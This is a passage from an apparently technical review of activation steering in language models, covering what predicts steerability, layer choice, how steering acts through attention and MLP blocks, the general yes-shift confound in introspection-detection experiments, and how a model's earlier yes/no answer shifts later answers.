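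Part of the link with effect size comes from the experimental design. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the vector shorter. If the differences all have length $L$ and the average cosine similarity between pairs of them is $r$, the average of many has length about $L\sqrt{r}$. With $r = 0.25$, the vector is half as long as a typical difference. Braun and colleagues used a strength of 1 for most of their experiments, so low agreement would have weakened the push even if the vector's direction had been perfect. The link with wrong-way questions is more informative, because shortening a vector shouldn't by itself reverse its effect.

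The other predictor is separation along the vector. Braun and colleagues projected the training activations onto the line through the two averages and measured how far apart the two groups were relative to their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{+}^2 + \sigma_{-}^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions on the line. If the means are +1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give a $d'$ of 4 and the groups hardly overlap, while standard deviations of 2 give a $d'$ of 1 and they overlap heavily. Higher separation was correlated with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the answer the wrong way.

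For the behaviours that were hard to steer, the thesis reports other directions along which the two groups barely overlapped. The two answers could therefore be told apart from the activations, but the difference in means captured that distinction poorly.

Both predictors come from one old model, but there is some evidence that they could apply more widely. Tan and colleagues found that largely the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in Llama-2-7B chat and Qwen-1.5-14B chat. This suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour and the questions than on the model.

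### Which activations to average

If the questions are the problem, a better prompt might produce a better vector. The thesis tested seven types of training prompt, which used three elements alone and in combination: an answer already written in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five in-context examples. When no answer was written in, the activation came from the prompt's last token, just before the model would have answered.

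For a given behaviour, vectors from different prompt types often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no prompt type was clearly better than the others, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were generally easy to steer with the rest.

Nearly unrelated vectors can work equally well, as a simple example shows. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but if the answer depends only on the first number, they have the same effect on it. The other numbers may still matter for particular questions, and the thesis found signs of this. Across individual questions, the effects of different prompt types were much less closely related, and sometimes negatively correlated. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore differ in which questions they help and which they harm.

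High agreement is a reason to expect successful steering when comparing behaviours under one type of prompt, but not when comparing types of prompt. Prompts with an instruction or in-context examples gave much higher agreement than prompts with only an answer written in, but they didn't produce better steering. This may be because the instruction adds nearly the same difference to every pair, whether or not that difference is useful.

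Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found that the choice of activations mattered a great deal. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to mention a topic, adopt a style, refuse, or give wrong answers. They added the vector the same way each time and changed only the text and the positions that supplied the activations. Another language model judged whether each reply showed the behaviour and was still readable.

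Activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the reply, gave an average success rate of 0.476. Activations from replies that already showed the behaviour, without the prompt, gave 0.216 at the last token and 0.198 when averaged over all tokens. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal comes mainly from the model's state just before it shows the behaviour, and much less from text that already shows it.

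Tasks such as giving the opposite of a word allowed a cleaner test, because the work is finished once the answer appears. On these tasks too, activations from just before the answer steered far better than activations averaged over text that included it. Ye and colleagues improved their vectors further by subtracting the activation for text with the same final question and opening words but no request for the behaviour. For vectors based on averages in Gemma-2-9B, this raised the success rate from 0.601 with ordinary contrasting examples to 0.863.

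These success rates are the best from a search over many layers and strengths, so they overstate what a user would get from one setting chosen in advance. The main ranking still held when Ye and colleagues chose the settings using separate questions.

The thesis is the closer comparison for yes/no answers, and it found that reading activations before the answer was no better than reading them at the answer token. The two results may be compatible. In the yes/no procedure, both halves of each pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer token, so the subtraction removes much of what the rest of the text contributes. The weakest activations in Ye and colleagues' tests came from whole replies with no question before them. The thesis also measured a shift in one token, whereas Ye and colleagues needed the behaviour to show in a full reply.

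### Layers that work and layers that do nothing

Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer on the same 50 questions per behaviour that they used to report their results, which can make the best layer look better than it is. Tan and colleagues used separate validation questions and also chose layer 13 of 32 for Llama 2 7B. Middle layers have since become a common default.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows that this default can fail completely. Billa used a vector to steer Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris. Steering at layer 13 of 26 didn't change the model's text at all, but with steering at layer 22, the model placed Big Ben in the heart of Paris. In OLMo-2-1B, steering at layer 8 of 16 had no effect, but steering at layer 13 did.

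Billa uses the logit lens to predict which layers will work for steering. This method applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which the correct token ranks first. Using 24 pairs of words, such as "metal" and "wood" or "Europe" and "Asia", Billa compared each concept's best score with the largest rise in probability from steering. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in all five models.

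Many of the pairs had scores close to zero and barely responded to steering, which makes the correlation look stronger. Among pairs with scores above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. These figures come from only 9 to 14 pairs per model. Billa measured changes in probability, so the results depend partly on each answer's starting probability.

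The reason for the correlation is clearest at the very end of the network. If we add a vector after the last layer, and ignore the final rescaling, the log-odds of Yes change by

$$\Delta\ell = c\,v \cdot (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}})$$

where $w_{\text{Yes}}$ and $w_{\text{No}}$ are the rows of the output matrix that produce the two logits. A vector that doesn't line up with the difference between these rows has no effect on the answer. Billa found such a case in the pair "even" and "odd". The logit lens gave the correct word for 27% of prompts, but when he passed the steering vector itself through the output step, "odd" ranked below more than 13,000 other tokens. Steering raised its probability by less than one percentage point.

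None of Billa's pairs was Yes and No, and his method may not carry over easily to that pair. The formula gives the largest shift to a vector that points at the word Yes, which is the answer-word trap again. A high score would show that a vector can raise the log-odds of Yes, but not that it changes the behaviour behind the answer. A low score at a middle layer does not always rule out steering either, because the vector can affect the answer through what the later layers do with it. Steering at layer 13 worked for many behaviours in Llama 2 7B, although in the models Billa examined, concepts became visible through the logit lens only in roughly the last quarter of the network.

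### From the vector to the answer

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how later layers process vectors that change whether a model refuses a request. They studied three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. About a tenth of the connections between a model's components were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect. In two of the models, vectors from three training methods had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections they relied on overlapped by about 90% or more. This fits the thesis's finding that vectors pointing in different directions can have similar effects.

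A steering vector could change the attention weights, which determine how much an attention head draws from each token, or the content that the head copies. To separate the two, Cheng and colleagues ran each model with and without the vector, and repeated the steered run with one part frozen at its unsteered values. Freezing all the attention weights reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, while freezing the copied content reduced it by 64%.

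Simple arithmetic explains why steering can work without changing where a head looks. Suppose a head gives weight $a_j$ to position $j$ and copies content through a matrix $M$. If we add the same vector at every position, and again ignore rescaling, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_j a_j\,M(h_j + c\,v) = \sum_j a_j\,M h_j + c\,M v$$

because the weights add up to one. The extra term $c\,Mv$ is the same wherever the head looks. Each head therefore passes on its own transformed copy of the vector. When Cheng and colleagues projected these copies onto the vocabulary, they found words related to refusal and harm, even in cases where the original vector gave nothing readable.

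The steering vector acts through both the attention heads and the MLP blocks. Removing the vector from what the heads copied directly, while leaving its indirect effects in place, reduced the steering effect by 47%. Removing it from the input to the MLP blocks reduced the effect by about 45%. These reductions can't simply be added together because each component also feeds the ones after it.

In Sun and colleagues' study, by contrast, persuasive text worked mainly by changing which tokens an attention head attended to. Prompts and steering vectors may therefore produce the same answer through different mechanisms. But the two studies used different tasks and models, and Cheng and colleagues added their vector at every position, including the prompt. Tan and colleagues added theirs only at the last token. In that case, a head picks up the vector only in proportion to its attention weight on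 that token, so changes in attention could matter more. Freezing the attention weights while the model gives a one-word Yes or No answer would test this directly.

### How strong a push to use

Within a moderate range, increasing the strength usually shifts the answer more. Tan and colleagues varied the strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and summarised each vector by the slope of a line fitted to the average effects. A vector with a slope of 2 would add about 2 to the log-odds of the desired answer at a strength of 1.

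Increasing the steering strength eventually damages the text. Panickssery and colleagues limited the strengths they used because both GPT-4 and human readers judged that longer replies got worse at high strengths. Measuring only the log-odds can miss this, because the log-odds can rise even while the model becomes less likely to say either Yes or No. Reporting the combined probability of the two answers would reveal the problem.

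The same strength can also change the activations by very different amounts, depending on the vector. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa's vector for "Europe" and "Asia" had a length of 112.5, compared with 13.9 for "even" and "odd", so a strength of 1 pushed the activations about eight times as far. Across concepts, longer vectors changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts more, with a rank correlation of 0.96. To compare two vectors fairly, an experimenter needs to report the size of the change each one makes as well as its strength. Ideally, that size is given relative to the natural scale, which is the size of the change that a real difference in the prompt produces at the same place.

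## Whether steering changes one judgement or the general tendency to say yes

A steering vector can raise the log-odds of Yes by changing the model's judgement about the question, or by making Yes more likely for any question. Researchers have examined this distinction most closely in experiments where they ask a model whether it notices the steering.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports the experiment on Anthropic's Claude models that the others build on. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by saving the activation after a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average activation for other words. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials. Lindsey then added a vector and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" At the best layer and strength,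 Claude Opus 4.1 said yes and named the right word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without a vector, it never claimed to detect one.

The trials without a vector matter because some models answer yes even when no vector is added. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested Gemma3-27B before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials without a vector, and about as often in trials with one.

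But a false positive rate of zero doesn't rule out the possibility that the vector itself makes the model say yes. Yes is the right answer in every trial with a vector, so a vector that pushed all answers to Yes would produce a perfect detection rate. The answers would be true and would depend on the vector, but the model might not have registered anything unusual.

A steered model can name the right word without having detected anything, since it tends to talk about the concept anyway. A vector that makes both "Yes" and "bread" more likely could produce "Yes, it's about bread". Lindsey therefore counted only replies that claimed detection before mentioning the word. Another version of the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without saying yes. The detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials. This makes it less likely that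 the model said yes only as a way to mention the word, but the vector could still have made "Yes" more likely directly.

### Subtracting the general shift

The standard control is to add the same vector while asking unrelated questions whose answer is No. If $T$ is the target question and $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the controls, the specific effect is

$$S = \left(\ell_T^{\,v} - \ell_T^{\,0}\right) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_{C_i}^{\,v} - \ell_{C_i}^{\,0}\right)$$

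where $\ell^{\,v}$ is the log-odds of Yes with the vector and $\ell^{\,0}$ is the log-odds without it. The average over the controls estimates the general yes-shift. Here is an invented example:

| Question | Log-odds without the vector | Log-odds with the vector | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Can humans breathe underwater? | −6.0 | −4.3 | +1.7 |
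| Is the Earth flat? | −7.0 | −4.9 | +2.1 |

Steering raises the probability of Yes on the target question from 0.018 to 0.12, an increase of 2.0 in log-odds. The log-odds also rise by 1.9 on average for the two control questions, so only 0.1 of the increase is specific to the target. The two controls differ from each other by 0.4, so even that 0.1 could easily be noise rather than a sign of detection.

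### A general shift in an 8-billion-parameter model

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They added concept vectors to the tokens of one sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. They tested eight layers and five strengths, and compared each result with the model's answers to factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?"

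Without a vector, the log-odds of Yes on the detection question were −3.96. At layer 0 and strength 5, the vectors raised them by 3.19, which counted as 97.3% detection accuracy after adjustment for the model's original preference for No. But the same vectors raised the log-odds on the factual questions by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the average specific effect was −0.01.

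Even the largest general shift didn't make Yes the more likely answer. Adding 3.19 to −3.96 gives −0.77, which is a probability of about 0.32 for Yes.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) presents the same finding as a problem for small models in general. However, its yes/no test again covers only Llama-3.1-8B, and the layers, strengths and results match those in the first paper, so it appears to be the same data rather than a replication. The paper also contradicts itself. The main text reports −0.006 as the average difference between the detection and control shifts, and concludes that the vectors raise Yes on every question. An appendix reports the same number as the average control signal, and concludes that the model's answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the vector. The first paper's fuller results support the main text, but the evidence that the effect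 is entirely a general shift towards yes still comes from one model.

### Controls that barely move

Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1, with unrelated questions that the model normally answered No. The vectors didn't increase the rate of yes answers. The replies became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2, which Lindsey used for the detection results.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a steering vector to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model whether it had detected anything. The altered activations could still affect later tokens, but the vector no longer acted directly on the answer. Their controls included 16 questions whose answer is clearly No and eight whose answer is clearly Yes.

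In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. For the controls, they steered each model with the ten concepts it had detected most often and asked 20 unrelated questions, with 750 steered trials per question.

| Study | Model | Where the vector acted | Measure | Detection question | Unrelated controls |
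|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 0, strength 5 | Shift in log-odds | +3.19 | +3.22 |
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About two thirds of the way through, strength 2 | Written replies | About 20% detected and named | No rise |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Layers 21–42, strength 20 | Shift in probability of Yes | Up to 39.1 points | Under 0.2 points on clear factual questions |
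| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Layers 20–90, strengths 3.5–6 | Written replies | Up to 53.9% detected | Under 3% Yes on 17 of the 18 questions it normally answered No |

The exception in the bottom row was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which was answered Yes in 22.7% of trials. When Qwen named the wrong concept in the main experiment, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time, so the fruit question may not be entirely unrelated.

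Lederman and Mahowald also used the logit lens to measure how strongly the intermediate layers favoured Yes or No. On the control questions, steering mostly favoured No, although some injections raised Yes modestly in later layers. In trials where the model denied detecting a thought, the intermediate layers favoured Yes much more than they did without an injected vector, but the last layers suppressed this signal.

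### What could explain the disagreement

The most obvious difference between the studies is model size. Hahami and colleagues suggest that genuine detection may appear only in larger models. But the studies also differ in where they add the vector, how strong it is and what they measure, so a general shift toward yes in one small model is weak evidence that size is the cause.

The layer may matter more. In Llama-3.1-8B, injections at layer 0 raised the log-odds of Yes on the control questions by 1.66 on average, and injections at layer 4 raised them by 0.50. From layer 8 onward, the vectors lowered the log-odds of Yes on both kinds of question by up to about 0.4. The other studies mostly added their vectors in the middle or later layers. At those depths, Llama-3.1-8B didn't show a general shift toward Yes either, but it also didn't show any specific detection.

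The strengths aren't directly comparable, because Hahami and colleagues rescaled each vector to a length of one before multiplying it, whereas Lederman and Mahowald multiplied the original activation difference. A vector of fixed length also usually has less effect in later layers, where the residual stream vectors tend to be longer, so the small effects in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B may be partly due to weak steering.

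Written replies can hide a large shift toward Yes when the model strongly favours No to begin with. If the log-odds of Yes start at −8, a general shift of 3.2 toward Yes would produce only about six Yes answers in 750 trials. Lederman and Mahowald's low counts alone therefore couldn't rule out a general shift. Their logit lens results make one less likely in their models, but Lindsey's control relies on written replies and could miss it.

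Probabilities have the same problem. On Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' factual questions, the probability of Yes changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, but this could still be a large change in log-odds. A rise from 0.01% to 0.11%, for example, would increase the log-odds by 2.4. They also plot the changes in the logits, but their main comparison between question types uses probabilities.

Lindsey considered another possible explanation, that the vectors make the model less confident in all its answers. On questions whose answer is No, lost confidence and a yes-shift both raise the log-odds of Yes. Questions whose answer is Yes can separate the two, because a yes-shift raises the log-odds of Yes and lost confidence lowers them.

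Hahami and colleagues used only controls whose answer was No, so they can't fully rule out that the shifts came from the model losing confidence. But the loss of confidence would have to shift answers to detection questions and factual questions by nearly the same amount. For example, a vector that halved all log-odds would do that only if both kinds of question started with about the same log-odds.

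Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' Yes questions provide a better test. If their vectors had halved the log-odds of a Yes from +9 to +4.5, its probability would have fallen by 1.1 percentage points, well above the changes they found. But if the log-odds had started at +14, halving them would have lowered the probability by less than 0.1 points, which they could have missed.

Lederman and Mahowald's results hint that steering makes models somewhat less confident in their weaker answers. Before steering, both models wrongly said that ordinary household fires can destroy diamonds. With steering, Qwen said yes in 51.5% of trials and Llama in 30.1%. A bias towards answering no could also explain these results. The researchers asked each question only once without steering, so the models may already have been undecided.

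### Controls that resemble the question

Clear factual questions may be too easy to reveal a general tendency to say yes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked four questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The vectors changed the probability of Yes on these questions by up to 25.8 points, and in several versions of the prompt the change was larger than on the detection question.

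One general shift in log-odds could produce both the large change on the confusing questions and the tiny change on the factual ones, because the same shift changes the probability of an uncertain answer more than that of a firm one. But it doesn't explain why six questions with no clear answer, such as "Is a calzone a pizza?", moved by no more than 8 points when they started near 50% on average.

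Lederman and Mahowald kept the wording of the experiment but changed what it asked about. They told Qwen that a researcher could give it the feeling of having hands, and would do so in half of the trials. With a concept vector at layer 30 and strength 6, the model said it had hands it could feel in 29% of trials. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, the steered model said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies, while the unsteered model always said no.

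Both rates were lower than the rate for the real detection question, so some of the effect seems specific. But its size depends heavily on which control question is used. Subtracting the Yes rate for the question about breathing underwater removes almost nothing, while subtracting the rate for the question about having hands removes a large part of the apparent detection. A vector may also raise Yes answers only for strange claims in a particular format, which can't be detected with ordinary factual questions.

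Even a closely matched control can introduce a new difference. Lederman and Mahowald also showed the steered model a transcript involving another model and asked whether a thought had entered that model. At many layers, the steered model said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. At some early layers it said yes much less often, which Lederman and Mahowald first took as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They later found that a long prompt about the model itself also reduced the yes answers at those layers. With a short prompt about another model, the gap often remained but was smaller, so prompt length had caused much of the original difference.

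A naturally worded question can cause a similar problem in large models. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. Steering raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Many of the extra yes answers may therefore have had little to do with detecting the concept.

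### How a document in the prompt changes the effect

The same vector can have very different effects depending on the surrounding text. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' basic setup, injection raised the probability of Yes from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that argued that language models can examine their own earlier states, explained how information from earlier tokens remains available, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's study. With this document, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

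Converting these averages to log-odds gives:

| Prompt | Log-odds without injection | Log-odds with injection | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | −6.2 | −5.8 | +0.4 |
| Document about introspection | −4.8 | −0.4 | +4.4 |

The document alone raised the log-odds by 1.4, and the vector alone raised them by 0.4. If these effects added up, the probability with both would be about 1.2%. The document therefore made the model much more responsive to the vector, as well as slightly more likely to say yes. These results are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, so the response to any one vector could be very different.

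Length and a positive tone don't explain the result in this setup. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried meaningless filler text, a cheerful text about gardening, an essay about human introspection and a poetic document. Accuracy reached at most 57% with these texts, compared with 70% with the document about model introspection. Accuracy gives equal weight to trials with and without injection, so guessing scores 50%.

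When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", injection raised Yes by 36.2 points even without any document, and accuracy was highest, at 84%, with the meaningless filler. But a model could answer this question from the concept's effect on its activations without recognising that anyone had changed them.

The document had the opposite effect in Llama-3.3-70B, where accuracy fell from 75.2% without it to 37.9% with it. This was largely because the document made the model much more likely to answer yes to the detection question. With the document, the model answered yes in 97% of trials where there was no thought to detect.

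### Opposite vectors and questions without Yes

Replacing concept vectors with random vectors of the same length tests whether any disturbance is enough to make a model say yes more often. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study, random vectors raised the probability of Yes by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors in the same prompts. This rules out random disturbance as the main cause, but the concept vectors could still share a component that makes the model more likely to say yes to any question.

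Macar and colleagues tested that possibility more directly, using 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B. They found the direction that best separated the average detected concept from the average undetected one, then swapped the two groups' components along it. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0% in the first group and rose from 8.8% to 34.2% in the second, but the results should have fully reversed if this direction alone controlled detection. Swapping everything except that component had a similar effect, so a single direction can't explain detection.

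They also steered along the difference between two concepts in both directions. If steering changed the log-odds of Yes linearly, reversing a vector that raises them would lower them. But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions led to detection. Lindsey likewise found that reversed concept vectors could work about as well as the originals.

These results are evidence against a simple yes direction inside the vectors, but they don't rule out a general shift toward yes with a more complicated cause. If any sufficiently large change weakened the model's tendency to say no, a vector and its reverse could both make Yes more likely. Macar and colleagues find features in the later layers that promote a default No, and injected vectors suppress them. The control questions are needed to test whether this suppression also affects answers to unrelated questions.

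Other tests don't ask for a yes or no answer. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B for the number of the affected sentence. Its accuracy reached 88% at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing. The model also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger vector with up to 83% accuracy. A general tendency to say yes can't explain either result. Information about the vector was clearly reaching the output, even though the model's yes or no answers didn't show it.

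The ability may still be quite simple. After injection at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer increased its attention to the altered sentence more than to any other. The model could answer correctly by choosing the number of the sentence that received the most attention, without representing that someone had changed its activations.

### Yes and true are different directions

A model can also represent a statement as true without leaning towards the word Yes. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) shows how easily researchers can mix up truth with the form of a sentence. The study found that the activations after simple statements separate true from false along two directions, which can be written as

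$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $\mu$ is an average for the topic. $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for one negated with a word such as "not". The direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements. The direction $t_P$ also separates them, but it reverses when the statement is negated.

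A difference in means computed from affirmative statements alone points along $t_G + t_P$. Suppose the two directions are at right angles, with lengths of 1 and 1.5. A true affirmative statement then scores $1^2 + 1.5^2 = 3.25$ along the combined vector, but a true negated one scores $1^2 - 1.5^2 = -1.25$ and looks false. Including equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$, just as balancing the answers cancels the average difference between Yes and No. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* later showed that even this doesn't yield one fixed truth direction.

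Neither of these directions is a yes direction. The form of the statement belongs to the text that the model reads, while Yes is the answer that it gives. A vector could make a statement seem true, help the model answer correctly, or simply favour the word Yes. Four questions can separate these effects:

| Question | If the vector makes the statement seem true, Yes... | If it improves accuracy, Yes... | If it favours the word, Yes... |
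|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that Paris is in France? | rises | rises | rises |
| Is it true that Paris is in Spain? | rises | falls | rises |
| Is it false that Paris is in France? | falls | falls | rises |
| Is it false that Paris is in Spain? | falls | rises | rises |

Only the bottom two questions, with their reversed wording, can distinguish a vector for "this is true" from one for the word "Yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' factual controls include some questions whose right answer is yes and some whose right answer is no, but none reverse the wording. A small change in the answers to those controls is therefore evidence against both a shift toward yes and a tendency to accept any statement as true, but a large change wouldn't have shown which of the two was responsible.

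## The direction that a model's earlier yes or no writes

In the last two sections, experimenters built the vectors and added them. A model's own earlier answer can have a similar effect, because the word Yes or No stays in the conversation and changes the activations that later answers depend on. *Written Once, Read Differently*, a single-author preprint by Armstrong, measures this effect, traces it inside the network and then removes it. Armstrong calls it self-commitment, meaning that the answer to one question shifts the answer to a different question about the same thing.

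Seeing its first answer also affects how a model answers the same question a second time. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered, or told it nothing new, and asked again. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer, compared with 32.5% when that answer was replaced with "xx". A model could produce this result just by repeating the letter of its first answer. Repetition is a less likely explanation for answers to Armstrong's questions, since someone who calls chess a game might be less willing to call it a sport.

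### One changed word

The questions cover 120 entities: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups. Each category has six yes/no questions. For activities, the questions are whether the activity is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby or dangerous. Six questions make 15 pairs, and Armstrong asks each pair in both orders, which gives 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in total.

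Each pair of questions becomes two conversations. Both contain the first question, a one-word answer that Armstrong writes into the model's turn, and the second question. The one-word answer is Yes in one conversation and No in the other. The conversations differ only in that token, so any difference in the model's second answer must come from that token. As a check, Armstrong copied the token's starting embedding from the Yes conversation into the No conversation. This reproduced the whole effect to within about 1% in every model.

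Armstrong repeated the experiment three times with 40 different entities each time. Each run used half of the entities to choose layers and rank attention heads, and the results come from the other half. Armstrong also averaged all results over two system prompts, one with "Yes or No" and one with "No or Yes", which reduces the effect of the options' order.

### The chess example in numbers

The coupling between two questions is the change in the log-odds of the second answer when the first answer switches from No to Yes:

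$$C = \ell(q_2 \mid q_1\text{: Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid q_1\text{: No})$$

The commitment direction of a question is the matching difference in the residual stream at the answer token, at a chosen layer:

$$d_q = h(q\text{: Yes}) - h(q\text{: No})$$

Armstrong removes the effect with the ablation formula from the first section. Here $g$ is a single direction shared by questions from different topics, and the replacement value $\mu$ is the average of $h \cdot g$ on ordinary text.

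In an invented example, the residual stream has only two numbers and the first question is "Is chess a game?". The activation at the answer token is (3, 1) after Yes and (−1, 0) after No, so the commitment direction is (4, 1). The shared direction $g$ is (1, 0), and $\mu$ is 0.4.

Suppose the later layers turn an activation $(a, b)$ into log-odds of Yes as follows:

- Is chess a sport? $0.5 - 0.45a - 0.2b$
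- Is chess mainly a hobby? $-0.3 + 0.3a + 0.2b$

Ablation changes the two activations to (0.4, 1) and (0.4, 0), which leaves only the difference in the second number.

| Second question | Log-odds after Yes | Log-odds after No | Coupling | Coupling after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is chess a sport? | −1.05 | +0.95 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Is chess mainly a hobby? | +0.80 | −0.60 | +1.4 | +0.2 |

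After the model calls chess a game, its probability of calling chess a sport falls from 0.72 to 0.26, and its probability of calling chess a hobby rises. Removing one direction reduces the first effect to 10% of its original size and the second to 14%.

In all the real models except Qwen3-0.6B, switching the first answer changed the probability of Yes on the second by an average of 0.06 to 0.22, ignoring the sign. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average was 0.71, and an earlier Yes made a later Yes more likely in every pair, so the model may be doing little more than repeating its first answer. In many larger models, an earlier Yes tended to make a later Yes less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, it made a later Yes more likely in only 19% of pairs.

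### What the first answer writes

Armstrong found that pairs of questions with more similar commitment directions tended to have higher coupling, with a rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.85 across the 22 models. Similar wording alone could produce this pattern, but the correlation was still between 0.27 and 0.68 after controlling for the similarity of the questions' text and of the activations before the answer. In networks with the same architecture but random weights, the correlation was between −0.31 and 0.19.

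A rank correlation measures only the order of the couplings, so in a model where nearly all of them are negative, questions with similar directions may just have the least negative couplings. The prediction is better when the model answers the second question firmly. Among instruction-tuned models, the average correlation was 0.75 when the model, asked the second question alone, gave one answer a probability of at least 0.99, and 0.53 when both answers had probabilities below 0.90.

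Armstrong provides stronger evidence by removing $g$ at every position across a band of layers, chosen to include those where the answer affects later tokens. This left at most 17% of the coupling in every model, while removing a random direction left between 75% and 106%. The result held at every level of confidence in the second answer, with an average of 6% of the coupling remaining whether or not the model was nearly certain. The ablation is therefore unlikely to appear effective only because firm answers are hard to move.

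Ablating $g$ only at the answer token, at the one chosen layer, removed less of the coupling, leaving between 16% and 88% of it in instruction-tuned models. By that layer, later positions have already taken in some of the information, so the edit can't block all of it.

Armstrong also added a question's commitment direction to the No conversation at this one place, then split the vector into a shared part along $g$ and a remainder specific to the question. For this test, $g$ came from the other topics, so the direction for a chess question would have excluded all questions about activities. The question-specific part accounted for between −3% and 16% of the coupling, and in most models the shared part accounted for far more. Gemma-2-27B is an exception, with 12% for the shared part and 15% for the question-specific part, although both figures varied a lot between runs.

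These results make the correlation with similarity harder to interpret. If the question-specific part has so little effect, two questions probably don't influence each other through a component that only they share. Their directions may instead be similar because the model represents the questions as related, and that relationship may also determine how $g$ affects the answer to the second question.

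### More heads in larger models

Information from the first answer can reach the second question only through the attention heads. Armstrong ranked the heads by their estimated contribution to the coupling. The estimate is the difference between a head's outputs in the two conversations multiplied by the gradient, which measures how a small change in that output affects the log-odds. Armstrong then patched the outputs of the ten highest-ranked heads from the Yes conversation into the No conversation.

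| Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned model | Correlation of similarity and coupling | Coupling left after ablating $g$ | Coupling carried by ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.56 | 0% | 107% |
| 1.5B | 0.70 | 8% | 144% |
| 3B | 0.73 | 10% | 70% |
| 7B | 0.72 | 13% | 41% |
| 14B | 0.53 | 6% | 61% |
| 32B | 0.74 | 15% | 58% |
| 72B | 0.81 | 10% | 28% |

Ten heads can account for more than 100% of the coupling because other heads have the opposite effect. In the 1.5B model, ten heads accounted for 144%, and when Armstrong knocked them out, the remaining coupling was −36%.

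The last column falls unevenly with size, while ablating one direction works about equally well at every size. Other families show the same general pattern. Ten heads carried between 41% and 79% in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 28% to 40% in the two largest. Ten random heads never carried more than 10%. Larger models also have more heads, so ten heads are a smaller fraction of the total. The results therefore show that more heads take part in larger models, but not that a larger proportion does.

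Armstrong's ranking probably found heads that mattered because it uses each head's estimated effect on the answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead ranked heads by how well their outputs predicted which answer a model preferred. Some correlations were as high as 0.97, but intervening on the top heads didn't consistently do better than intervening on random ones.

Armstrong patched each head's whole output, which doesn't separate which tokens the head attends to from what it copies from them. So it is unclear whether an earlier Yes redirects attention, as persuasive text did in Sun and colleagues' study.

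### Why the same vector can raise one Yes and lower another

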